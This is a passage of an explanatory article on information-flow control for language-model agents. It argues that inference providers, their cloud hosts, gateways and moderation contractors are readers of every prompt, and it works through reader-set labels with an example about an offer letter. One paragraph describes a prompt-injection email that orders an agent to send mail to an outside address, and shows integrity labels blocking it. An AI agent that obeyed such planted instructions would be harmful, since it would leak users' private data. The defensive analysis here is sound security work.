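# Treating the inference provider as a reader of data in information-flow control for language-model agents

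## What does an agent send to its model, and what is information-flow control?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model and carries out the tool calls the model requests, such as reading a file or sending an email. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds the prompts and runs the tools. It often runs on the user's computer. The model usually runs elsewhere, at an inference provider, which is the organisation that operates the model and receives the prompts. Providers may in turn use subprocessors, which are other organisations, such as cloud hosts, that handle the data on the provider's behalf.

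Information-flow control is a computer security technique that is about half a century old. It attaches labels to data, keeps them attached as a program copies and combines the data, and checks them before the data leaves the system. Security researchers now apply it to agents, mainly to stop attackers from tricking an agent into sending private files to a stranger. They usually place the checks on tool calls, but an agent also sends data every time it queries its model, and sends a lot of it over a working session.

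### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop with three possible actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish and answer the user. The scaffold keeps a conversation history, which is a list of messages from the developer, the user, the model and the tools. Each time it queries the model, the scaffold turns this history into a single prompt. It has to send the history because the model has only that and a list of tool descriptions to work from. The model returns either a request for a tool call or a final answer.

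A real loop looks much the same. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the programmer's machine and queries the model over the web. Suppose the programmer asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. The first query holds the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, a note on which folders it may write to, the current working directory, and then the request itself. (Even this much gives something away. The directory path in Bolin's example contains his user name.)

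The model replies with a tool call to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The scaffold runs the command locally, so the file's text has not yet left the machine. The scaffold then appends the command and its output to the list and sends the whole list to the model. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If the model then requests ten more commands in sequence, each of the ten further queries includes the README. When the programmer returns to complain about the diagram, the scaffold sends the README again, because the new message continues the same list. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data the agent sends grows with the square of the conversation's length.

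Engineers have several ways to reduce this, but none keeps the file from the provider. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse its computation on a prefix it has already processed, but the provider still receives the text. OpenAI's interface has an optional parameter that lets a scaffold refer to an earlier response instead of resending everything. Codex does not use it, partly because the provider would have to store the conversation, which conflicts with the zero-data-retention arrangement that some customers choose. When a conversation grows too long, Codex has the provider's servers compact it into a shorter list.

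Developers who build on Anthropic's models also send the full history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. The one exception, still in beta, is message threads, where the provider keeps the conversation and each later request carries only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. The choice of interface therefore affects how many times a file is sent to the provider, but sending it even once discloses it.

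### Labels and how they combine

Access control, the usual way to protect a file, determines who may open it. This has limited use here because the agent needs to open the file to do its job. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) observes that neither access control nor encryption directly enforces a policy about what an attacker may infer from a program's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files and commands. A sandbox can control whether an agent gets a user's location data at all, but information-flow control is needed to let the agent have the location and still keep it from reaching an outside network.

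In information-flow control, a principal is a person, organisation or system that a policy can name as a reader, owner or source of data. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) uses the word for users, groups and roles, and lets some principals act for others. If Amy can act for a group, for example, she can read whatever the group may read. One principal in the paper's main example is a firm that sells tax software.

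A label is a tag on data that records who may read it (confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (integrity). The simplest confidentiality scheme has two labels, **L** for public and **H** for secret. A published press release gets **L** and a draft contract gets **H**.

Labels are useful because they are ordered. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data with label ℓ₁ may flow into a place with label ℓ₂. Public data may go into a secret file, so **L** ⊑ **H**, but secret data may not go into a public one. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning argued that any sensible set of such labels must form a lattice, an ordered set in which every two labels have a lowest label at or above both. Most of her argument is about consistency. If data may move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must be allowed to move from X to Z, or a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid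 in one. The military levels (unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret) form a lattice in which each level is above the one before it.

The lowest label above two others is their join, written ⊔, and it applies to anything a program derives from data carrying those two labels. Denning's example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A report that mixes medical and financial information gets the join of the two labels, and it may flow only into places cleared for both. A higher label would also be safe, but it would block harmless uses.

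For the question of who reads an agent's data, two levels are too coarse. A file can be fine for one company to see and off limits to another, and "secret" does not tell them apart. A finer confidentiality label is a reader set: the set of principals who may read the data. In the notation of FIDES, the agent design that Costa and colleagues present, the lattice of reader sets works like this:

- S₁ ⊑ S₂ exactly when every member of S₂ is also in S₁. Data may move to a place with the same readers or fewer.
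- S₁ ⊔ S₂ = S₁ ∩ S₂. The join is the intersection.

Take a document x that A, B and C may read, and a document y that B, C and D may read. A program pastes them together. A may not see the half that came from y, and D may not see the half that came from x. That leaves

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A higher label in this lattice has fewer readers. The bottom is the set of all principals, which labels public data, and the top is the empty set, which labels data that nobody may read. Combining data with another input either leaves the reader set unchanged or shrinks it.

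How fast the sets shrink depends on how precisely the system can tell which inputs affected which outputs. In ordinary code this is often clear. If a program adds two numbers and ignores a third, the third number's label doesn't affect the label of the sum. With a language model, the system can't see which inputs affected the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open research challenge, since models mix all their inputs. Costa and colleagues adopt the cautious solution of giving the model's answer the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. Once the history includes a file that only A and B may read, no one else may read any later answer, even one that doesn't use the file.

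Integrity labels work the same way, but they track who could have influenced the data. In the two-level version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and a mix of the two is untrusted. When labels are sets of possible writers, the join is the union. If A, B and C could have written x, and B, C and D could have written y, then any of the four may have influenced the combination. The standard use of integrity labels is to defend against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains an order to send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. That email is untrusted, so the conversation that contains it becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential tool call from it.

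### Where data enters and leaves

A source is a point where data enters the system and receives its label, such as a tool that reads a file. A sink is a point where data leaves the system and some principal can observe it, such as a tool that sends email. The confidentiality check belongs at the sink, where every principal who can observe the data must be in its reader set. For example, text with the reader set {B, C} may be emailed to B but not to A, even though A was allowed to read part of the data it came from.

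In Myers and Liskov's model, a program that follows the label rules can handle secret data without leaking it, because information leaks only when it leaves the system through an output channel. The label on each output channel must therefore identify everyone who can read what comes out. In their example of a shared printer, if several people can pick up its pages, the printer's label has to identify all of them. Otherwise the check can approve printing a document that some of them aren't allowed to read, even if the document itself is labeled correctly.

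They also assume that the program runs on a machine the data's owners can trust. The firm in their example has tax software that uses a secret database, and they note that the firm cannot expect the database to stay confidential if the software runs, unencrypted, on a computer that the customer completely controls.

The same example shows why strict labels sometimes need to be relaxed. Only the customer may read the customer's income figures, and only the firm may read its database. The finished tax form derives from both, so the intersection of the reader sets is empty and nobody may read the form, including the person who has to file it. The solution is declassification, a deliberate, authorised release of data to readers whom its label did not allow. The firm judges that the form reveals little about its database and lifts its own restriction. It cannot lift the customer's restriction,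 because in Myers and Liskov's model each owner can loosen only the policy that the owner set.

Information-flow control aims for noninterference, which means that changing data an observer may not read changes nothing the observer sees. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes it as one party's actions having no influence on the outputs that the other party later sees. Suppose Carol may not read a salary file, and the agent runs twice, with a salary of 50,000 in the file the first time and 90,000 the second. If everything else is the same and noninterference holds, Carol sees exactly the same thing both times.

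This standard is hard to meet because data can leak without being copied. Denning's example is the line `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b was not zero beforehand, anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the program skipped the assignment. She called this an implicit flow, in which information leaks through the program's choice of action rather than the data the action carries. An agent that emails Carol a fixed greeting only when the salary exceeds some threshold leaks information about the salary in the same way.

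Costa and colleagues think full noninterference would be too restrictive for agents because, in effect, once a tool had read secret data, the agent could no longer call any tool with publicly visible effects. They instead use explicit secrecy, a weaker property that forbids copying secrets directly to an observer but allows leaks through the program's choices.

### Alice, Bob and the offer letter

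Alice has an offer letter in a file named offer.txt. Only she and Bob may read it, so its label is {Alice, Bob}. She asks her assistant, an agent on her own computer, to read the file and email Bob a summary. Company P provides the model and runs it on cloud host C's machines. Alice's request and the tool descriptions are public. The system tracks reader sets and checks them before it sends any email.

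| Step | What the scaffold does | Who receives data | Text of offer.txt included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries the model with Alice's request | P and C | No |
| 2 | Reads offer.txt, as the model requested | Nobody outside Alice's computer | – |
| 3 | Queries the model with the request and the file | P and C | Yes, in full |
| 4 | Sends the email the model wrote | Bob | A summary |
| 5 | Queries the model with all of the above and the email tool's result | P and C | Yes, in full, again |
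| 6 | Shows Alice the final message | Alice | No |

The only check comes at step 4. The model wrote the summary from a prompt that contained public text and the file, so the summary's reader set is everyone ∩ {Alice, Bob}, which is {Alice, Bob}. Bob, the only recipient, is in that set, so the check passes, as it should under the rules.

By then, the companies P and C have both received the full letter twice, though neither is in the label's reader set, {Alice, Bob}. Bob was entitled to the whole text but received only a summary. Every tool worked as intended, and no attacker was involved. The labels were right and the system combined them correctly, but it never compared them with the readers of the prompt. Should the call to the model count as a sink, with P and C as its readers, and if so, what can the assistant still do for Alice?

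## Who can read a prompt after it is sent to a hosted model?

Alice's offer letter went to two companies, P and C, but a real prompt usually goes through more. The user's computer encrypts the prompt before sending it, which hides it only from outsiders on the network. Any company that has to process the text, for example to choose a model for it or run the model on it, decrypts it first.

By the standard Myers and Liskov apply to a shared printer, any of these companies that can see the plain text is a reader, even if it has promised not to look. A company's promises still determine how long the text is kept and how many people get a chance to see it.

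A prompt may also include data nobody meant to send. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of a routine debugging command that lists the programs running on a machine. The output happens to contain an access key for a Microsoft cloud service, and the key then goes to the provider with the rest of the conversation history.

### Gateways, routers and the front door

Many companies send their agents' requests through a gateway, which forwards them to models and may log or filter them. A router is a gateway that also picks the provider. FINOS's *Hosted-provider data-handling exposure*, an entry in a finance-industry catalogue of threats to agent systems, covers sensitive data that goes through a gateway to an outside model whose provider gives no clear guarantees about encryption, retention or deletion. The bank can't control that data after it leaves the bank's systems.

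OpenRouter, a router that offers many providers' models through one interface, does not normally store prompts or answers unless the customer turns on logging or lets OpenRouter use them to improve its product in return for a 1% discount. But a company can read a prompt without storing it. OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material, even for customers who have chosen zero retention, and may keep what it flags for human review. It also has a model sort a small sample of prompts into categories for its usage rankings, and it keeps metadata on every request, such as prompt length and response time.

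OpenRouter also affects who reads the prompt next, because it chooses which provider receives it. Each provider has its own policy on retaining prompts and training on them, and customers can exclude providers whose policies they don't like. If Alice's employer leaves those settings alone, any provider the router might choose is a possible reader. The employer would have to either fix the route or treat all of those providers as readers.

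A gateway can also change the contracts under which a prompt is handled. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, lists Anthropic and OpenAI as subprocessors for its AI Gateway product, and OpenAI lists Cloudflare as a subprocessor. Cloudflare can therefore handle the same prompt twice, first as the customer's gateway and then as the service that receives incoming traffic for OpenAI.

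Before a prompt reaches the model provider, it can pass through a content delivery network, a set of servers close to users that accept connections on another company's behalf. OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses, and the decryption stays in the chosen region. Anthropic also uses Cloudflare to route traffic, according to a copy of its subprocessor list on ConductAtlas. An employer may therefore have to count Cloudflare as a reader even if it has never bought anything from Cloudflare.

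### What the provider keeps

The provider needs the prompt in plain text to run the model. It could delete the prompt after the model answers, but often keeps it by default.

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers that detect misuse. Some features keep further copies for the customer to use later. For instance, the Responses interface stores answers for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off, and uploaded files remain until someone deletes them or they expire.

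Anthropic's developer documentation and privacy help pages describe retention differently. *API and data retention*, in the developer documentation, states that most models do not retain conversation content by default. *How long do you store my organization's data?*, in the help pages, commits only to deleting API prompts and answers within 30 days. A cautious customer should plan for 30 days of retention.

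OpenAI and Anthropic also cache prompts as intermediate numbers that the model computed from the text. OpenAI may store these numbers, encrypted, on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds them in memory until the cache expires. OpenRouter doesn't count in-memory caching as retention, so it will send zero-retention requests to providers that cache prompts in memory. Because the numbers are derived from the prompt, they should carry the same label as the prompt under the rule for combining labels.

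People at the provider read few prompts, mostly ones a classifier has flagged. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), only a small group of approved reviewers can open stored conversations with its most capable models, and a log they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI may send samples of flagged content to outside firms. Its July subprocessor list (OpenAI, 2026) includes TaskUs and Accenture as content moderators for the API and Cinder as the supplier of the moderation platform. TaskUs does this work in the Philippines.

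A classifier can flag a harmless prompt by mistake, exposing it to moderators who don't see unflagged prompts. Alice's assistant can't predict when this will happen, so a strict policy has to count the moderators as possible readers of everything the assistant sends.

Training is less of a worry for business customers. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, and Anthropic does not train on data it retains without express permission. But Xia and Park point out that some providers train on consumer users' conversations unless the users opt out. Whether a provider may train on Alice's data can therefore depend on which type of account her assistant uses, even if the model is the same.

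Courts and police can also become readers, through legal demands for data the provider still has. OpenAI's current data processing addendum, the contract that governs how it handles customers' personal data, commits it to telling the customer about binding law-enforcement requests where the law allows (OpenAI, 2025). A court can also make a provider keep data beyond its planned retention period, such as 30 days. For several months in 2025, a US court order in The New York Times's copyright suit made OpenAI keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

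### The companies behind the provider

OpenAI's July 2026 list has 19 outside subprocessors, and 17 of them handle data from the API. Several of these are customer support firms, which receive data only if the customer shares it in a support case. Six companies on the list supply cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. The list doesn't show which of the six will handle a given prompt, so Company C, the single cloud host in Alice's example, could be any of them.

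Suppose Alice's employer competes with Google and will let OpenAI see a document, but not Google. Trusting OpenAI is not enough if the model runs on Google's machines. Whoever controls a machine could in principle read the prompts processed on it, unless the host uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program works on it.

ConductAtlas's September 2026 copy of the Anthropic list includes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as cloud hosts. By default, Anthropic may route traffic to selected countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia, although it stores data in the United States. The hosts have subcontractors too. Google Cloud, for example, publishes a list of outside companies that perform limited activities for its customers, including technical support. Most of these companies will probably never see a prompt, but a customer who wants a complete list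 of readers has to check at least the hosts' subcontractors.

The provider isn't always obvious, either. A customer can get Anthropic's Claude models from Anthropic or through a big cloud company. Anthropic processes the data for the customer on its own API and in Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon Web Services (AWS) does so on Amazon Bedrock, its model service. Google Cloud offers both arrangements, one that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. A policy that allows data to go to "Claude" therefore doesn't specify which company may read it.

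AWS designed Bedrock so that its operators have no access to prompts, but the exceptions depend on the model, so two calls from the same account can have different terms. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days.

### What zero retention changes

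Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store prompts or answers after returning the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this to customers they approve. This is useful because no copy remains for a thief, a court or a curious employee to obtain. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises that its staff cannot review the content.

But even with zero retention, the provider reads every prompt, and so do most of its subprocessors. Zero retention removes three of the 17 API subprocessors on OpenAI's list: Snowflake, which stores data; Confluent, which helps manage infrastructure; and Cinder, the moderation platform. Cloudflare and all six cloud hosts remain. The moderation firms TaskUs and Accenture remain too, perhaps because they also do customer support.

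A zero-retention contract does not cover every feature. Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code execution tool for up to 30, even for customers with such a contract. Its API does not block these features for them, and Anthropic treats using one as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement. In an agent, though, the scaffold usually chooses the feature, and Alice may not know. Anthropic handles this better under its arrangement for US health data, where the API rejects most requests that use an uncovered feature.

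Tools can also send data to third parties. OpenAI lets models call remote MCP servers, which are outside services that provide tools through a common protocol. The server operator's retention policy applies to whatever the model sends there.

If a classifier flags content, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract. It also keeps the classifier results. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse. It may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models, with advance notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it.

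The largest exception concerns the strongest models. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for "Covered Models", which it considers more dangerous if misused. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping that one will work. The argument is reasonable, but the requirement was a bad fit for banks, hospitals and law firms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that even Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

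Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated in November 2026 for the new Fable 5.2, still sets a default retention period of thirty days. Eligible customers can get zero retention with the Fable models for a limited time. After that, Anthropic wants them to move to a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. OpenAI announced a similar system in August. Its automated checks look for patterns across a customer's stored prompts, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. In both designs, the customer controls the stored copy, but the provider still has to process the live prompt.

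### Article 28 and the right to object

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives customers some say over subprocessors. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. If Alice uses her assistant at work, her employer is normally the controller and the inference provider is a processor.

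Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's prior written authorisation to use another processor. The controller can approve each new subprocessor individually (specific authorisation) or agree in advance that the processor may use subprocessors (general authorisation). Under general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object. In both cases, the processor must bind the subprocessor to the same data protection obligations and remains liable to the controller if the subprocessor fails to meet them.

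OpenAI and Anthropic both use general authorisation, the latter in Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*. At OpenAI the process works like this:

1. OpenAI announces the change, possibly only in a blog post or a notice inside its products. Customers who subscribe get an email.
2. The customer has 30 days to object.
3. OpenAI looks for a commercially reasonable alternative.
4. If OpenAI finds no feasible alternative, or the two sides haven't settled the matter within 30 days of the objection, either of them may end the affected service. OpenAI refunds fees the customer has prepaid for the remaining period.

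This lets the customer leave but not block a new reader. A customer who misses the announcement gets the new reader by default. Readers do change. OpenAI's April 2025 list (OpenAI, 2025) had Microsoft processing customer data in 16 countries, and by July 2026 the number had risen to 23.

Article 28 and OpenAI's addendum cover only personal data. Alice's offer letter qualifies because it is about a person, but her employer would need some other contract term to control which subprocessors see a secret chemical formula.

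### When the readers change

Until June 2026, a company that used Claude on Bedrock had good reason to leave Anthropic off its list of readers. With every Claude model there before Fable 5, the data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, a customer had to choose a setting that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS included the command for this setting in its launch instructions.

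Somebody at each company had to opt in to this disclosure, but the setting applied to the whole account, so the person who changed it may not have been the person who wrote the agent. AWS now calls that setting "legacy" and offers another in which AWS does any human review itself and shares nothing with the model's developer. So a policy for Fable 5 on Bedrock that correctly listed Anthropic as a reader in June was out of date within months.

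New features can also add readers. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison was trying to identify the search engine behind Claude's new web search when he found that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its subprocessor list. He then asked Claude to search for pelican facts, and its ten results exactly matched Brave's (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic Trust Center*). The list disclosed the new reader, but the model writes the search queries that Brave receives, and it might include part of a confidential file it has just read.

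Sometimes a fault exposes text to strangers. Xia and Park mention a 2023 fault in ChatGPT that let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. No contract or subprocessor list could have named those people in advance, so a policy can't list them either. Whoever writes the policy can only consider the risk when deciding which companies to trust with the text.

The table lists the recipients that a policy for Alice's prompt would have to name, or deliberately rule out.

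| Recipient | Examples | What it can read | With zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway or router | OpenRouter, Cloudflare AI Gateway | Every prompt it forwards | Still reads every prompt |
| Content delivery network | Cloudflare | Every prompt it decrypts for the provider | No change |
| Inference provider | OpenAI, Anthropic; AWS for Bedrock | Every prompt, plus stored copies, often for 30 days and longer if flagged | Still reads every prompt and may keep some flagged content |
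| Cloud host | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon, Cerebras | In principle, every prompt on its machines | No change |
| Data storage and infrastructure contractors | Snowflake, Confluent | Data they handle for OpenAI | Both drop out |
| Moderation contractors | TaskUs, Accenture, Cinder | Samples of flagged content | Cinder drops out |
| Model developer, when another company runs the model | Anthropic, for Fable 5 on Bedrock in June 2026 | Every prompt to that model, under the terms at the time | Not available for that model at the time |
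| Services behind the provider's tools | Brave Search, remote MCP servers | Whatever the model sends them | Their own policies apply |
| Courts and authorities | A court hearing a lawsuit against the provider | Whatever the provider still has and must hand over | Much less to hand over |

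## How can labels decide whether a prompt may be sent?

If the call to the model counts as a sink, the companies that receive the prompt are its readers, and the scaffold can check them the way it checks the recipients of an email. A prompt may go to a provider only if the provider and every company that receives the prompt through it belong to the prompt's reader set.

A prompt usually contains several messages, each with its own label. Write R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ for their reader sets and D for the set of principals who can read the prompt once it leaves. The scaffold may send the prompt only if

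D ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

The right-hand side is the join of the messages' labels in Denning's lattice. This join is the intersection of the messages' reader sets, so a company has to appear in every set, and one message whose set omits it blocks the whole prompt.

This check is easy to write backwards. Costa and colleagues allow data to be sent through a tool when S ⊑ R, where S is the data's reader set and R is the set of readers of the channel. For reader sets, ⊑ means that the right-hand set is a subset of the left-hand one, so the condition is R ⊆ S. A programmer who read it as S ⊆ R would let the agent post Alice's offer letter to a company-wide mailing list, because both people who may read the letter are on the list.

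The rule also fails if D is wrong. For this reason, *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) treats creating an output channel as a sensitive operation. It leaves this to trusted code that knows the physical device and can reject a label that doesn't match it. For a hosted model, that code would need to know the route, the provider's subprocessors and the features the request turns on. Any of these can change while Alice's software stays the same.

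### One letter blocks the whole conversation

Alice's request and the tool descriptions are public, so anyone may read the first prompt, including P and C. The scaffold sends it, the model asks for offer.txt, and the scaffold reads the file. Reading it breaks no rule, because the letter hasn't left Alice's computer. (Myers and Liskov suggest an extra check on reading for sensitive items such as passwords.)

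The second prompt contains the request and the letter:

everyone ∩ {Alice, Bob} = {Alice, Bob}, and {P, C} ⊄ {Alice, Bob}.

The scaffold refuses to make the call. The letter stays on Alice's computer, and Bob doesn't get his summary.

Suppose Alice gives up and asks for a lentil soup recipe in the same conversation. The scaffold builds the next prompt from the whole history, which still contains the letter, so the reader set is still {Alice, Bob} and the scaffold again refuses to send it. In the basic labeled agent that Costa and colleagues describe, the scaffold keeps one label for the history and joins the label of each new message to it, so the reader set never grows.

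To get her recipe, Alice needs a prompt without the letter, for instance in a new conversation. The scaffold also has to leave out anything derived from the letter. If a program on her computer had extracted the salary into a note, the note would have the same label as the letter, {Alice, Bob}.

Two documents can't always be sent together, even when each can be sent to a provider on its own. Suppose Alice has a lease labeled {Alice, P, C} and a medical report labeled {Alice, Q}, where Q is a second provider that runs its own machines. She can ask P about the lease and Q about the report. A prompt that contains both documents has the reader set {Alice}, so she can't ask either provider to compare them.

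How often this happens depends on the default labels. Costa and colleagues normally label the user's messages public, though their design allows other labels. With that default, if Alice types her salary into a request, the scaffold will send it to any provider. This is reasonable if she knows who runs the model and regards typing as consent. For a file without a label, the cautious choice is the empty reader set, but then an assistant on an ordinary laptop would stop at the first file it opened. An employer would probably want a default such as {Alice, P, C} for ordinary documents, with stricter labels for the exceptions.

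Finer labels also help. In Costa and colleagues' design, a tool that returns structured data can label each field separately. A calendar tool could label the times of Alice's meetings {Alice, P, C} and her private notes {Alice}, so the scaffold could send the times and leave out the notes.

The scaffold also has to label the provider's answer. Myers and Liskov warn that data sent between two computers can lose its restrictions on a round trip if the channels have badly matched labels. Suppose the scaffold sends the calendar to P and gets back a list of Alice's appointments. If the scaffold labels the list public because it came from outside, the agent is allowed to email her appointments to anyone. Giving the answer the join of the labels in the prompt, as Costa and colleagues do, prevents this.

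### Relabeling the answer comes too late

That cautious labeling of answers causes label creep, where labels grow stricter until they block harmless work. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an answer shouldn't have to carry the label of a document in the prompt if that document made no real difference to the answer.

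In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A search returns a trusted page that gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The model can answer from the trusted page alone, so there is no need to treat the answer as untrusted.

Their system works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the full set of documents, C, and gets an answer y.
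2. It looks for a less restrictive label L′ that would still support the answer. For each candidate, it keeps only the documents whose labels are at or below L′ and measures how likely the model finds y without the others.
3. It picks a suitable L′ and runs the model again on the reduced set of documents.
4. It returns the new answer with the label L′.

(Here C stands for the context, not for the cloud host in Alice's example.) The test in step 2 uses a utility score U, which is higher when the model finds the answer more predictable. The system accepts L′ if

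U(y given all the documents) − U(y given the reduced set) ≤ λ,

where λ is the loss that the designer will tolerate. The method can misjudge which documents mattered, and an attacker may be able to mislead it. Such mistakes can make the new answer worse, but they can't give it an unsafe label, because step 3 never shows the model the excluded documents.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on questions about invented people, with facts scattered over 14 documents that each had a unique label. Each question had roughly 16,000 possible combinations of documents, and the search found exactly the right labels for about 86% of the questions. In a small test on agent conversations, it found a more permissive label than their baseline did in over 85% of cases.

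But this method can't protect the letter from P. Suppose a conversation contains Alice's offer letter and a public web page, and she asks for the office address, which is on both. The search finds that the page is enough to answer her. The second answer depends only on public text, so the agent may send the address to anyone. But P and C already received the letter in step 1, and measuring the answer against the full set of documents in step 2 uses the letter again. The guarantee covers who may read the returned answer and was not designed to cover who read the prompts that produced it.

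The labels could help if the scaffold applied them before sending the prompt. P and C are known by then, so the scaffold can leave out every message that either of them isn't allowed to read and send the rest. This doesn't require measuring influence. The drawback is that the scaffold can't detect whether the omitted messages mattered, and the model may answer confidently without them.

A small model on Alice's own computer might help with that. In the test on invented people, a 7-billion-parameter model picked the right labels as often as a 70-billion-parameter one, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggest using small models to label the answers of larger ones. A local model could run the first two steps on everything, and the scaffold could then send P only the reduced set, provided P and C may read all of it. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, which would require the local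 model to produce a decent first answer.

### Who can lift a restriction?

A plain reader set doesn't record who imposed it. If Alice agrees to let P and C read her letter, the scaffold can't determine from {Alice, Bob} whether that decision is hers to make.

Myers and Liskov's decentralized label model adds this information. A label contains one or more policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers whom that owner allows. Owners are the sources of the data. In the label

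{o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃},

the owner o₁ allows r₁ and r₂, while o₂ allows r₂ and r₃. The effective reader set is the set of principals whom all the owners allow, which here is {r₂}. When a program combines data, the result keeps the policies from every source.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to compare the offer with her company's internal pay scale, which belongs to the personnel department, HR. She has already agreed that P and C may read the letter. HR allows only Alice and Bob to read the pay scale. The prompt's label is

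{Alice: Alice, Bob, P, C; HR: Alice, Bob}.

The effective reader set is {Alice, Bob}, so the scaffold blocks the prompt. The same set blocked the letter before, but now the label shows that HR has to agree and that asking Alice again won't help.

HR can agree by declassifying the data. A process that runs with HR's authority copies the data and either adds readers to HR's policy on the copy or removes that policy, leaving the original's label unchanged.

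The precise condition uses the ordering on labels. One policy is at least as strict as another if it has the same owner and allows no additional readers. A label L₁ may flow to a label L₂, written L₁ ⊑ L₂, if every policy in L₁ has a policy at least as strict in L₂. To declassify, the system makes a label L_A that contains, for each principal whose authority the process has, a policy with that owner and no readers. The process may then change L₁ to L₂ if

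L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A.

A policy with no readers is as strict as its owner can make it, so L_A covers any policy that the process has the right to loosen. L₂ must preserve every other policy. A process with HR's authority has L_A = {HR: no readers}, so it can change HR's policy to allow Alice, Bob, P and C. The effective reader set then contains P and C, and the scaffold may send the prompt. A process with only Alice's authority can't make this change, because neither L_A nor L₂ would preserve HR's old policy.

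An agent that always ran with Alice's full authority could release her data by mistake or because an attacker's text caused the model to do so. Myers and Liskov give this authority to small pieces of code. In their bank example, the customer owns the policy on an account and the bank is only a reader. When the customer makes a deposit, the bank has to update its record of total assets, and only a trusted component called the totaller can release the amount for that purpose. In an agent, a dialog box that asks Alice before adding P to a label could play a similar role, while the rest of the scaffold runs without her authority.

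The difference between owning and reading matters less once data reaches a hosted model. In another of Myers and Liskov's examples, medical researchers run patient records through an outside supplier's statistics package. The package is labeled as a reader but not an owner, so it can use the records but can't pass them on. This works because the package runs on a platform that enforces the labels. P runs the model on its own machines or on C's, where Alice's labels have no effect. Calling P "a reader but not an owner" would describe its contractual duty, but nothing in the system would stop P from sharing the prompt, so the rule has to count everyone behind the provider in D from the start.

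Whether a prompt may be sent also depends on who vouches for the list of recipients. In the later version of the model, a channel's readers appear in policies with owners, as the readers of data do. Suppose P supplies the label {P: P, C} for the connection to its model. Alice's calendar, labeled {Alice: Alice, P, C}, can't be sent over that connection, even though both recipients are in her reader set. As Myers and Liskov explain, a principal accepts a list of readers only from an owner who can act for that principal. P can't act for Alice, so P's word about its own subprocessors isn't enough. Somebody with Alice's authority has to check the list and create a channel labeled {Alice: P, C}. In a company, this would more likely be the security team than Alice.

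### Letting a subprocessor act for the provider

In this model, "p acts for q" means that p has all of q's powers, including the right to read whatever q may read and to declassify whatever q owns. The relation is transitive, so if p acts for q and q acts for r, then p acts for r.

With acts-for, a recipient no longer has to be named in the reader set if it can act for someone who is. Formally, for every recipient d in D, there must be a reader r in the effective reader set such that d acts for r. This lets the members of a group read the group's files.

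A company could use the same device for subprocessors. If it declares that C acts for P, a calendar labeled {Alice: Alice, P} is readable by Alice, P and C. This keeps the label short and matches the usual description of a subprocessor as a firm that works on the provider's behalf. The company can instead list every recipient in the label, as in {Alice: Alice, P, C}. At this point both labels allow the same readers.

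They diverge when P adds another subprocessor, M, to run some of its models. The recipients of a prompt are then D = {P, C, M}.

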